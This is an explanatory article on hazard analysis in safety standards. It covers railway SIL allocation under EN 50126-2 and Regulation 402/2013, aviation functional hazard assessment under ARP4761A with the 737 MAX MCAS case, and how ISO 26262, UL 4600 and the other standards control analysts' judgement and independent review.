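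Suppose a railway orders new trains, and no code of practice or reference system covers their brake and door controls. The railway estimates the risk from the hazard "the train moves while a door is open". The numbers in this example are invented.

The railway decides to tolerate at most one fatal accident of this kind in a billion train operating hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. For 200 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year, that is at most one such accident in 1,000 years.

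Most of the times this hazard occurs, nobody would die. The railway estimates that someone is stepping through a doorway in 25% of cases, that the dispatcher on the platform fails to stop the train in time in 50%, and that the fall is fatal in 8%. The dispatcher is an external barrier, a protection outside the system that the supplier builds. Multiplying the three gives the chance that the hazard leads to a death:

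0.25 × 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.01

The tolerable hazard rate (THR) is therefore a hundred times higher than the tolerable accident rate:

THR = 10⁻⁹ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

The railway gives this rate to the supplier, whose design must keep the hazard below it. The supplier doesn't need to know how the railway arrived at the figure.

The supplier now analyses the inside of the black box and finds three electronic functions that could each cause the hazard alone. Brake control could release the brakes, traction control could start the motors, and door control could open a door while the train is moving. Since any one failure is enough, the three failure rates must add up to no more than the THR. Each function's share of the THR is its tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR), which determines its SIL. The calculation excludes mechanical causes, such as a broken brake rod, because the supplier controls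 them through codes of practice.

| Function | TFFR per hour | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| Brake control | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 |
| Traction control | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 |
| Door control | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 |

The SIL table assigns a level to each band of rates:

| TFFR per hour | SIL |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

The rate covers only random hardware failures. Safety integrity also includes protection against systematic errors, which has no numerical rate, according to Abbott Risk Consulting's *Application Notes 9* (2022). A supplier of a SIL 3 function must therefore both meet the rate and develop the function with the rigour the standards require at that level.

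To meet the brake target, the supplier uses two independent channels, and the brakes release only if both fail. Each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and claim 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but this is the confusion of rates with probabilities that CENELEC warns about. A failed channel stays failed until someone notices, so the result depends on the time T between tests. The chance that both channels fail within one interval is about (10⁻⁵ × T)², and dividing by T gives the hourly rate:

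Rate = 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × T

The rate is 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ with a test every 24 hours, well below the target of 4 × 10⁻⁸, but rises to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ with a test every 30 days, which is too high. The supplier's design is safe only if the railway tests the brakes often enough. The test therefore becomes an application condition, and because it is a new operating rule, the supplier must go back to the railway through the return path.

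The railway's estimates matter just as much. If the railway assumes that the dispatcher stops the train in 90% of cases instead of 50%, the THR rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷. With the same 40% share, the TFFR for brake control rises to 2 × 10⁻⁷ and its SIL drops from 3 to 2, even though the train hasn't changed. At a station without a dispatcher, this barrier doesn't exist. The European Commission requires explicit estimates to be robust enough that minor changes in the assumptions don't lead to significantly different requirements. This is hard to achieve when an estimate is close to the edge of a SIL band.

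### The common safety method

Regulation 402/2013 applies to anyone who proposes a change to the railway system in an EU country, apart from certain systems it excludes. The change can be technical, operational or organisational. If it has no effect on safety, the proposer doesn't need to follow the risk management process. Otherwise the proposer judges whether the change is significant, using six criteria:

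- how bad a failure could credibly be
- how novel the change is, for the sector or for the organisation
- how complex it is
- whether the proposer can monitor it and intervene
- whether the proposer can reverse it
- how much it adds to other recent changes that did not count as significant

The last criterion stops a railway from dividing a large change into many small ones, which is similar to splitting driving situations to lower an ASIL. If the change is not significant, the proposer only has to document why. A significant change makes the whole process compulsory, including an independent assessment.

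The process resembles the hourglass model. It begins by defining the system and looking for hazards, then uses the three acceptance principles to derive safety requirements. The people responsible for each requirement must demonstrate that the system meets it. If they discover a new hazard while doing so, the proposer must assess it and add it to the hazard log.

Under the regulation, a hazard that one organisation passes to another counts as controlled only when the recipient has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution. In the brake example, the supplier can't close the hazard just by mentioning a daily test in a manual that the railway may not read.

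An amendment in 2015 set two numerical design targets for failures of technical functions:

| Credible direct result of the failure | Target per operating hour |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident, typically affecting many people and killing several | 10⁻⁹ or less |
| Critical accident, typically affecting very few people and killing at least one | 10⁻⁷ or less |

"Direct" means that no other failure has to happen first. The risk needs no further reduction if the proposer controls systematic errors with suitable processes, records the conditions of use and demonstrates that the function meets its target. According to the Office of Rail and Road, this is an important exception to the British rule that railways must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

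In a fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year, a function that just meets the 10⁻⁹ target fails dangerously about once in 200 years. At 10⁻⁷, it fails dangerously about once in two years, though not every such failure causes an accident.

The targets apply to the design of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, not to purely mechanical ones or to a country's railway as a whole. A proposer may use a less demanding target if the failure doesn't lead directly to the accident and external barriers provide the same level of safety. The *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (2022), from the EU's railway agency (ERA), gives examples of technical functions, their target classes and the use of such barriers.

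These are also the strictest design targets a country can require for mutual recognition, under which it accepts an assessment made in another country. A country can require stricter targets only through a notified national rule that maintains its existing level of safety. In the worked example, the supplier's target of 4 × 10⁻⁸ for brake control is stricter than the regulation's target of 10⁻⁷ for a critical accident, because the railway limited the hazard as a whole, while the regulation sets a target for each function.

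EN 50126-2 is entry 99 on the European Commission's list of harmonised railway standards, which Decision 2026/803 updated in the Official Journal of 13 April 2026. The listing gives a presumption of conformity, but a project that makes a significant change must still follow the process in Regulation 402/2013.

### Hazard management at Crossrail

Crossrail built the railway under central London that opened in 2022 as the Elizabeth line. Its procedure, by Sutherland and James, shows how a large project applied the regulation. The procedure predates the hourglass and refers to older editions of EN 50126, but Crossrail faced the same problem of dividing the work between a client and many contractors.

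Crossrail's contractors identified the hazards in their own systems and entered them in a database for the whole project. Each entry stayed "new" until Crossrail's safety team reviewed it and marked it as open or a duplicate. Contractors could not delete entries, and a journal recorded every change. Contractors proposed safety measures and supplied the evidence, but only the safety team could close a hazard, and only after testing and commissioning.

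Crossrail's contractors had more to do than suppliers do in the hourglass model, where the supplier receives a tolerable hazard rate to work to. Crossrail set no safety targets for individual subsystems beyond legal requirements, so a contractor that used explicit estimation had to propose the SILs itself. Crossrail then relied on its review to catch any SIL that was too low.

Contractors first ranked hazards with a matrix of five frequency classes and five consequence classes. A hazard that could kill one person was intolerable if the event was likely to happen more than once in 100 years. If the event was likely less than once in 1,000 years, the hazard was still classed as "tolerable" rather than negligible, so the contractor had to show that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable. The door hazard in the worked example would fall into this class even though it meets its target.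 The frequency classes were not entirely clear, because the procedure describes a "frequent" event as one that probably happens daily but puts the midpoint of that class at once in six months.

A contractor could ask to transfer a hazard to another contractor that was better placed to control it, but the other contractor had to agree. Hazards that the design could not remove went to a review panel. If the panel agreed that operating or maintenance rules could control a hazard, it moved the hazard to a separate file for the companies that would later run the railway. A daily brake test, for example, would have gone into that file, with an action that stayed open until the future operator had added the test to its own procedures.

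## How does ARP4761A assess the failures of an aircraft's functions?

ARP4761A describes how to assess hazards, first for the whole aircraft and then for each system. Its companion, ARP4754B, describes the development process that turns the results into requirements for the engineers. The aircraft manufacturer is responsible for the whole hazard analysis, whereas a railway and its supplier divide theirs between them.

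The ARP4761A process starts with a functional hazard assessment (FHA). Analysts list the aircraft's functions, such as slowing down on the ground, and ask what would happen if each one failed or occurred at the wrong moment.

### From the aircraft to its systems and back

Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, show where each assessment falls in the development process. For an airliner's brakes, the sequence works roughly like this:

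1. Aircraft FHA: analysts classify the effects of losing the function "slow the aircraft on the ground". How the aircraft brakes doesn't matter yet.
2. Preliminary aircraft safety assessment: they work out which systems share the function (wheel brakes, wing spoilers and reverse thrust) and which of these must not fail together.
3. System FHA: the wheel brake team repeats the exercise for its own system's functions.
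4. Preliminary system safety assessment: the team examines a proposed design, often with a fault tree, and derives requirements such as two independent hydraulic supplies.
5. System safety assessment: once the design exists in detail, the team checks it against those requirements, using failure data and tests.
6. Aircraft safety assessment: analysts combine the results for all systems and check the aircraft as a whole.

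Under ARP4754B, engineers validate the requirements from the preliminary assessments, checking that they are correct and complete, and pass them down from the aircraft to its systems and then to individual pieces of hardware and software. Separate standards cover the development of software (DO-178C) and electronic hardware (DO-254). Engineers then verify that each part meets its requirements, starting with the individual pieces and working up to the whole aircraft.

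An error in the FHA can go undetected through all of this. Mbaye and colleagues point out that a poor FHA can produce the wrong requirements, and testing an aircraft rigorously against them doesn't make it safe.

Requirements can also get lost between the two processes. CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024), an agreement between the aviation authorities of Brazil, Canada, the European Union and the United States, reports that manufacturers don't always record operating assumptions, such as runway width, as requirements for the aircraft. They then fail to reassess those assumptions when they modify the aircraft. SAE International's *AIR4757 ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds information on parts of ARP4754B that users may find unclear.

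### Five severity classes

The FHA gives every failure condition a severity class. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to comply with the American rules for large aircraft, defines the classes and the probability allowed for each. The last column gives the usual development assurance level (DAL) for each class.

| Class | Typical effects | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
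|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 10⁻³ or less, no calculation needed | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
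| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

Analysts consider the effects on the aircraft, the crew, the passengers and people on the ground, and the worst effect decides the class.

The probability covers equipment failures, while the DAL determines how rigorously the manufacturer must search for mistakes in requirements, design and software. Carmakers derive an ASIL from severity, exposure and controllability, whereas in aviation severity alone sets the starting level. The pilots' ability to cope affects that level only by changing how severe the failure condition is.

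### Where one in a billion comes from

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", but doesn't put a number on that term. In its circular, the FAA interprets it as a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The agency first attached numbers to such terms in 1982, when aircraft were acquiring more and more systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

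The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the usual derivation. The aim is fewer than one fatal accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause such an accident, each may use one-hundredth of the total:

10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The 100 is an assumption. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each just meeting its target, would have three times the intended accident rate.

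For a single condition, the target is still very strict. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years. Together they fly 75 million hours, so a condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 7% chance of occurring at least once. This fits the FAA's definition in words, which says that the condition is not expected to occur in the life of all aircraft of that type.

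Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the target. It also says that meeting the target doesn't necessarily prove compliance.

A separate requirement, at least as important, is that no single failure may be catastrophic. The manufacturer must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. Preventing a crash therefore can't normally depend on a single bolt, even one with an excellent service record. The FAA allows some exceptions. A manufacturer may disregard a failure if any experienced person would agree that it won't happen, but may not use probabilities to argue this. It also doesn't have to assume that a single failure coincides with operating or weather conditions that are themselves extremely remote. The FAA may accept other well-justified exceptions case by case.

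The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule change published in the same month as the circular, standardised the criteria across aircraft systems, including flight controls and engines.

### Landing without wheel brakes

Suppose an airliner touches down at 70 metres per second (136 knots) with 1,500 metres of runway ahead. With working brakes it stops in 700 metres. Without them, air resistance, spoilers and reverse thrust slow it by only 1 metre per second squared. These numbers are invented and the constant deceleration is a simplification, but they are enough to fill in an FHA. The aircraft reaches the end of the runway at:

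√(70² − 2 × 1 × 1,500) = 44 metres per second, or 85 knots

CATA has agreed minimum severity classes for aircraft that leave the runway. Leaving it above 60 knots is catastrophic, above 30 and up to 60 knots is at least hazardous, and at 30 knots or less is at least major.

If the pilots get a warning of the failure during the flight, they can divert to an airport with 2,300 metres of runway ahead of them after touchdown. The aircraft then leaves the runway at 34 knots, with the passengers braced and fire engines waiting.

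| Failure condition | Phase | Effect | Severity | Probability target per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss of wheel braking, unannounced | Landing | Pilots discover the failure after touchdown; aircraft leaves the runway at 85 knots | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹, and no single failure may cause it | A |
| Total loss of wheel braking, announced in flight | Landing | Pilots divert and prepare the cabin; aircraft leaves a longer runway at 34 knots | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B |
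| Partial loss that doubles the stopping distance | Landing | Aircraft stops 100 metres before the end of the runway | Major | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Loss of the brake warning while the brakes work | Flight and landing | Pilots would not learn of a later brake failure | Major | 10⁻⁵ | C |

The first two rows describe the same brake failure. Their effects differ because in one case a warning gives the pilots time to choose a better runway.

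The second row is close to a boundary. With another 50 metres of runway, the aircraft would leave it at 27 knots, and a manufacturer might want to classify the event as major. CATA warns against basing a classification solely on whether the speed is around 30 knots. The FAA's earlier, stricter policy treated an uncontrolled excursion as catastrophic from about 30 knots, unless the manufacturer could justify another class. European regulators used their own speed scale. Such differences led some manufacturers to change their designs.

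The third row reflects a special rule for brakes that no single failure may more than double the stopping distance. The fourth follows the FAA's advice to treat the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition, normally a major one.

CATA's standard conditions also affect the result. Analysts should assume an airport 5,000 feet above sea level and a crosswind of at least 10 knots, which make the case more severe. But they may also assume a dry runway and a touchdown at the right point, and they may ignore buildings and vehicles beyond the runway's edge. These more favorable assumptions could understate the severity of a real accident on a short runway in the rain.

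### What the table demands of the design

The failure in the first row can happen only if both the brakes and the warning fail. In the preliminary system safety assessment, the team checks whether its design makes that combination rare enough. If the brakes just meet the second row's target of 10⁻⁷, the warning can be out of order at no more than one landing in 100 for the combination to reach 10⁻⁹.

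Nobody notices a broken warning while the brakes work. The FAA calls this a latent failure and wants manufacturers to eliminate dangerous ones where practical. Otherwise they can limit the time that the failure stays hidden, so that the failure rate multiplied by this time is at most 1/1,000. A warning circuit that fails once in 100,000 hours meets the limit if the aircraft tests it every 100 hours:

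10⁻⁵ × 100 = 1/1,000

The combination then has a probability of 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁰, one tenth of the target. The FAA prefers automatic tests, such as those run at each system start-up, to maintenance checks at long intervals.

As with the train's two brakes, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one computer controls both the brakes and the warning, the team must change the design, no matter how rarely the computer fails.

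Analysts search for such connections in three ways. In a common mode analysis, they look for shared parts, power supplies, software and mistakes. In a zonal safety analysis, they examine each area of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. In a particular risk analysis, they take an event such as a burst tyre and work out what it could destroy, which might include both hydraulic lines to the brakes.

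Averaging could also make the brakes look safer than they are. An aircraft lands once per flight, so a manufacturer could divide the risk of a failed landing on a ten-hour flight by ten and report that as the hourly risk. The FAA prevents this by applying the target to each flight as if it had lasted one hour.

### When the analysis relies on pilots

The hazardous rating in the second row depends on the pilots noticing the warning, understanding it and diverting. The FAA lets manufacturers rely on this response, but they must check that the warning appears, and that pilots will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. Pilots and human factors specialists help judge this, and complex cases may need a simulator or a test flight.

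If the pilots' task passes these checks, analysts may assume that the pilots will do it. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how likely pilots are to make a mistake, whereas the railway example gave the dispatcher a 50% chance of stopping the train. One wrong assumption about people can therefore lower the assessed severity by one class and weaken every requirement that follows from it.

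This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its automatic trim function, MCAS, moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from one sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

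The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's assumptions in September 2019. Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". It expected pilots to recognise the problem, counter it with the control column and trim switches, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with other alerts, so the crews had to sort out several apparent problems at once.

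The classification also affected the design. Indonesia's accident investigators noted in October 2019 that a major rating did not require Boeing to give MCAS input from a second sensor, although the aircraft had two. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that could fail because of one faulty sensor.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel convened by the FAA, also found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function, which made its effect on the whole aircraft hard to recognise. The panel called for assessments that consider the whole aircraft and for more attention to human factors throughout certification. The NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess its assumptions in light of all the alerts a failure could trigger, and that the FAA develop better methods for testing how pilots respond.

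In a 2020 law on aircraft certification, the US Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, which the FAA's 2024 circular does. Manufacturers should now also consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all. This makes optimistic assumptions easier to find, but manufacturers may still assume that pilots will respond correctly if the checks support it.

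### What changed in 2023

ARP4761A covers the aircraft as a whole more fully than the 1996 version did. SAE International does not list the changes in its public summary, so the details here are second-hand. *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, a page from Jama Software, which sells requirements software, lists four additions. The paper by Mbaye and colleagues confirms that the current process includes the aircraft-level assessments, but it does not confirm all four additions.

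The preliminary and final aircraft safety assessments are now formal steps. They matter because several modest failures can have a more serious effect together. Losing one set of spoilers may be minor and losing one thrust reverser may be major, but losing both on a short runway could be hazardous.

Cascading effects analysis traces how one failure spreads. For example, the loss of an electrical supply may disable some of the brakes, which puts more load on the rest until they overheat. A team that examined only the electrical system would probably miss the overheating.

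In model-based safety analysis, engineers describe the components, their possible failures and their connections in a formal model. Software then searches the model for combinations of failures that lead to a failure condition. When the design changes, engineers can update the model and repeat the search instead of redrawing a fault tree by hand. De Bossoreille and Delavault (2023) developed such a method, using the modelling language AltaRica, to support the preliminary and final system assessments. They applied it to one simple example and identified control loops, which are common in aircraft, as one of the difficulties.

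A new appendix covers how to assign DALs to functions and items. The principle resembles decomposition in ISO 26262. The previous edition of ARP4754 already let a manufacturer use lower levels if two independent functions both had to fail before a catastrophe could occur. The manufacturer could develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to level C. In the braking example, the second and fourth rows require level B for the brakes and level C for the warning. Since losing both is catastrophic, the manufacturer would have to raise the brakes to A or the warning to B.

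### Aircraft without a pilot to rely on

Mbaye and colleagues think the FHA works well enough for conventional airliners, but they expect it to work less well for air taxis, firefighting drones and other aircraft whose software does part of the pilot's job. For example, the pilot is normally responsible for avoiding a storm. If software has to do it, a poor decision becomes a design problem, and the FHA has to cover hazards that arise even though nothing has failed. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind for cars.

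Severity also becomes harder to judge. If a drone with nobody on board crashes in a forest, the damage may be slight, but the same crash over a city could kill people. The same drone may also need different functions for different jobs, such as surveying a fire and delivering supplies. ARP4761A specifies what the FHA table must contain and gives examples, but it has little guidance on how to identify the functions, so different experts can produce different lists. Experience helps experts identify the functions of a familiar airliner, but they have little experience with new kinds of aircraft.

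Mbaye and colleagues propose a computational functional hazard assessment with three steps. First, software searches accident reports and other operational data for hazards that might apply to the new aircraft. Next, engineers describe the aircraft's functions and their interactions in a formal modelling language. They then simulate many combinations of failures, weather and human actions to see which become dangerous. They update the model and rerun it as data arrive from real flights.

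The analysts still decide what enters the assessment. For instance, they would judge whether an old report about a helicopter is relevant to an air taxi. Most existing software only helps them enter and organise hazards they have already thought of, so a tool that suggested new ones would be an improvement.

The proposal has limits, some of which Mbaye and colleagues acknowledge. Simulations take a lot of work to build and check, and they still reflect their builders' assumptions. Some incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they are incomplete. The paper presents a concept but no trial showing that analysts find more hazards with the tools than without them.

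EUROCAE published a report on applying ARP4754B and ARP4761A to new kinds of aircraft on 8 December 2026. According to EUROCAE's announcement, *New Publication* (Taylor, 2026), the report identifies where developers may need to adapt the two documents and proposes further work to supplement them while keeping their principles.

### The machine learning standard

Aircraft developers can't trace the inner workings of a trained machine learning model to requirements the way they trace ordinary code. SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard covers models on board aircraft and in air traffic management. Using a language model on the ground to draft a hazard analysis raises the separate question of tool qualification under DO-330.

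SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA based on the seventh draft, describes a first edition of the standard that covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The model must not keep learning in service. Developers still have to carry out an FHA, and they can't use the standard on board an aircraft if the FHA's result requires a DAL above C.

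In the braking example, a model that estimates how slippery the runway is might qualify if its worst error would be a major failure condition. A model that controlled the brakes would not qualify, because losing the brakes is hazardous even with a warning. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and the limit keeps the new methods out of the functions whose failure is most dangerous while engineers gain experience.

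The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The group plans separate reports on human factors and information security, which the draft leaves out. A second edition should cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EUROCAE aims to publish, by mid-2027, a study of what that would require.

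## How do the standards control the analyst's judgement?

Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation as "major" because it expected pilots to cope. The FAA's severity classes couldn't prevent that mistake, since it came from a judgement about how people would respond. All five standards depend on such judgements. They set some answers in advance, and for the rest they regulate who makes the judgement, what the team records and who checks it.

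### Where judgement enters

Analysts first have to decide where the system ends. Regulation 402/2013, the EU's process for significant railway changes, lists what a system description must contain, including the system's human elements, its exposure to vibration and the assumptions that limit the assessment. The regulation doesn't prescribe the boundary, but whoever proposes the change must manage the risks of integrating the system into the railway as a whole. ISO 26262 also leaves the boundary to the team. UL 4600 leaves less choice because its "item" includes infrastructure and support services, and the aviation process starts with the complete aircraft.

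Next, the team has to imagine the hazards. UL 4600's prompts come closest to a checklist, while the other standards rely on the team and whatever method it uses. If a code of practice or a reference system controls the risk, the railway regulation lets the team limit its search to checking that the code or system is relevant and looking for deviations from it. This saves work on familiar equipment, but the team will probably miss any hazard that the code doesn't cover.

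Aviation goes furthest in fixing the situations to analyse, at least for aircraft that leave the runway. For these cases, the authorities have agreed on a standard altitude, crosswind and runway surface. ISO 26262 only warns teams not to lower the ASIL by dividing situations too finely. Under ISO 21448 and UL 4600, the developer defines the operational design domain and so strongly influences which situations are analysed.

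The standards also differ in how they grade severity and likelihood. ISO 26262 provides classes for them, with percentages as guidance in an annex, and the aviation standards define severity classes by effects such as deaths. EN 50126-2 gives a band of failure rates for each SIL, but the railway estimates the probabilities used to derive those rates. UL 4600 prescribes no scale.

Aviation sets numerical targets for accepting the remaining risk, and ISO 26262 sets requirements for each ASIL. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 have the developer choose a criterion and justify it. A railway project chooses among three acceptance principles. Its independent assessor may not impose a different one, but can object that the project applied its chosen principle badly.

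Finally, the team has to decide when to stop searching for hazards. The railway process ends when the project has shown that the system meets all its safety requirements and no further "reasonably foreseeable" hazards remain to be considered. The team needs only enough detail to see where safety measures will control the hazards. ISO 21448 adds a statistical test of what the search missed, and UL 4600 uses performance indicators to keep checking after launch whether the list of hazards is complete. In an ISO 26262 or aviation project, reviewers judge whether the list is complete, and they may overlook the same hazards as the team.

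### Expert judgement in EN 50126-2

Clause 8.2.4 of EN 50126-2 covers expert judgement. CENELEC places it within risk analysis, next to the clauses on the risk model and on techniques for analysing consequences, so expert opinion is a normal input to a railway risk analysis. The 2015 draft called this part of the standard "guidance", but the published edition dropped that word from the heading and made the main clauses normative.

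Another clause limits reliance on expert opinion by requiring the project to check and update its assumptions throughout the system's life. Suppose an expert estimates that platform dispatchers stop a moving train in half of all cases. If the railway later removes the dispatchers, it must revisit the estimate and everything that depends on it.

Clause 8.4.2 covers variability in quantitative risk estimates. The corresponding clause in CENELEC's 2015 draft covered uncertainty in worst-case estimates and had separate headings for the "worst possible scenario", "reasonable estimates" and the "reasonable worst case". The example of the train that moves with a door open shows how much depends on the choice between them. As before, the railway tolerates one fatal accident in a billion operating hours and brake control gets 40% of the tolerable hazard rate, though the percentages are invented.

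| Approach | Someone in the doorway | Dispatcher fails to stop the train | Fall is fatal | Chance that the hazard kills | Tolerable failure rate for brake control, per hour | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable estimates | 25% | 50% | 8% | 1% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 |
| Reasonable worst case | 50% | 100% | 10% | 5% | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 |
| Worst possible scenario | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Beyond the SIL 4 band |

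The strictest target is a hundred times lower than the loosest for the same train and hazard. The worst possible scenario exaggerates the risk because the analyst multiplies three extreme assumptions that rarely hold together. The middle row describes a crowded platform without a dispatcher, a situation found on many railways. Two SILs are comparable only if both analysts took the same approach, so each analyst should record the approach used.

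These clauses are unlikely to change soon. CENELEC decided in May 2026 to confirm the 2017 text, and its draft of the 2024 amendment did not substantively change either clause.

### Choosing the higher class in doubt

A note in the HARA clause of ISO 26262 advises teams to choose the higher severity, exposure or controllability class if there is reasonable doubt. Notes in ISO standards explain requirements but don't add any, so the advice is strong but not binding.

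The advice can have a large effect. If a team hesitates between S2 and S3, E3 and E4, and C2 and C3, the lower classes add up to 7, or ASIL A, and the higher ones to 10, or ASIL D. A team that admits its uncertainty and follows the advice therefore gets more work than one that confidently picks the lower classes. A reviewer needs to question unexplained confidence as well as low ratings.

The other standards deal with doubt less directly. In aviation, the severity class is based on the worst effect, which favours caution, and ISO 21448's false braking example uses cautious traffic data. Regulation 402/2013 has no general rule to choose the higher estimate, and UL 4600 lets the developer argue that a doubt is acceptable.

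### Competence and the composition of the team

Part 2 of ISO 26262, on safety management, makes the company responsible for ensuring people have the skills and qualifications their tasks require. It doesn't prescribe who must take part in a HARA. A team of brake engineers could carry one out, although someone who knows how drivers behave would help when the team discusses controllability.

The railway regulation requires competent staff throughout the process and a team with wide-ranging expertise to identify hazards. EN 50126-2 has a clause on personnel competence. An annex found in both the CENELEC and international versions describes five roles: designer, verifier, validator, independent safety assessor and project manager. The annex is informative, so a project may define the roles differently.

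In aviation, pilots and human factors specialists join the analysis when it relies on the crew. UL 4600 highly recommends measuring the company's safety culture, which affects whether people with the right knowledge speak up.

Documented competence usually consists of qualifications and experience. An auditor can check these easily, but they are weak evidence that somebody is good at finding hazards. Qualified people can also be hard to find. ERA (2022) reports a shortage of experts who know both risk assessment and railways.

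### Recording the reasons

ISO 26262 requires a defined rationale for every severity, exposure and controllability class. In the motorway example, "C3, expert judgement" would be a poor rationale because a reviewer could only accept or reject it. "C3, because the driver behind has 0.9 seconds and most drivers need longer" would be better because a reviewer could check the number and dispute the claim about drivers.

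The railway regulation requires reasons at several other points:

- why a change is not significant
- why a risk is so small that the team has stopped analysing it
- which organisation must manage each hazard, and where the hazard came from
- why the proposer disagrees with part of the independent assessor's report

At the end, the proposer signs a declaration that all identified hazards and their risks are under acceptable control. The declaration covers only identified hazards, so nobody has to vouch for any that the team missed.

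Under UL 4600, the main product is the safety case, which contains the written reasons for the analyst's judgements. ISO 21448 calls for evidence that supports the acceptance criterion and the validation targets. In aviation, the functional hazard assessment (FHA) records the effect on which each severity class is based.

A written reason doesn't make a judgement correct. Boeing's assumption about pilots was documented well enough for investigators to find it later, but the people who approved the aircraft had accepted it.

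### Independent review under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 has three kinds of confirmation measure. A confirmation review checks an important document, such as the HARA or the safety case. A functional safety audit examines whether the project follows its safety processes, and a functional safety assessment judges whether the item achieves functional safety. Part 2 grades how independent the reviewer must be:

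| Grade | Who carries out the measure |
|---|---|
| I0 | Recommended only; if it takes place, someone other than the author |
| I1 | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Someone outside the team, who doesn't report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

For many measures, the required grade rises with the ASIL. A functional safety assessment needs I3 at ASIL D and I2 at ASIL C, but is only recommended at ASIL B. The HARA always needs I3, even if every event is rated QM.

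This exception is sensible because the reviewer is looking for ratings that are too low. If the grade depended on the ASIL, a team that underrated a hazard would also get a weaker review of its mistake. ISO 26262 makes the same exception for the impact analysis, in which a company decides how much a modified item differs from the old one.

An I3 reviewer may still work for the same company. A reviewer from another department can resist pressure from the project manager, but perhaps not from a board that wants the car on sale soon. The grades may also change, since DIN lists a revision of Part 2 that began in October 2024.

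ISO 21448 requires a review of the evidence before release, but has no comparable scale for how independent the reviewers must be. Companies that already apply ISO 26262 can use the same reviewers.

### Assessors on the railways

Clause 7 of EN 50126-2 covers organisation and independence. It treats the early phases, which run from the first concept to the system requirements, separately from the later phases, in which the supplier designs and builds the system. A project can therefore use one arrangement of roles while the railway judges risks and another while the supplier develops the brakes.

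If a project needs an independent safety assessment, the assessment takes place before the railway accepts the system. The assessor examines the safety case, reports whether the design meets the safety requirements and can add conditions for operation.

Regulation 402/2013 requires an "assessment body" for every significant change. It may be a person or an organisation, and may belong to the proposer's own company. According to ERA (2022), it must be separate from the people who design, assess, manufacture, operate or maintain the system. It must also have accreditation or official recognition, unless the national safety authority acts as the assessment body.

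The proposer appoints the assessment body, which should start as early as possible. It studies the change, checks how the project manages safety and quality, and judges both the process and its results without repeating the whole analysis. ERA's *Recommendation for Use 01* describes risk-guided sampling and "vertical slices", in which the assessor might follow one hazard from the log through its safety requirement and the design to the test report. This can expose a broken link, but it won't reveal a hazard that was never logged unless the assessor also thinks about what is missing.

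ERA wrote the recommendation because of confusion about the assessment body's role. Risktec's *CSM-RA and EN 50126*, an article from a risk consultancy, argues that the assessor under EN 50126 has the harder task, because they must give a professional opinion on whether the result is fit for its intended use. In Risktec's reading, the assessment body checks that the proposer has applied the process and evaluates the results. The two tasks do differ, but less than this suggests, because the regulation defines the assessment body's task as judging whether a system is suitable to fulfil its safety requirements.

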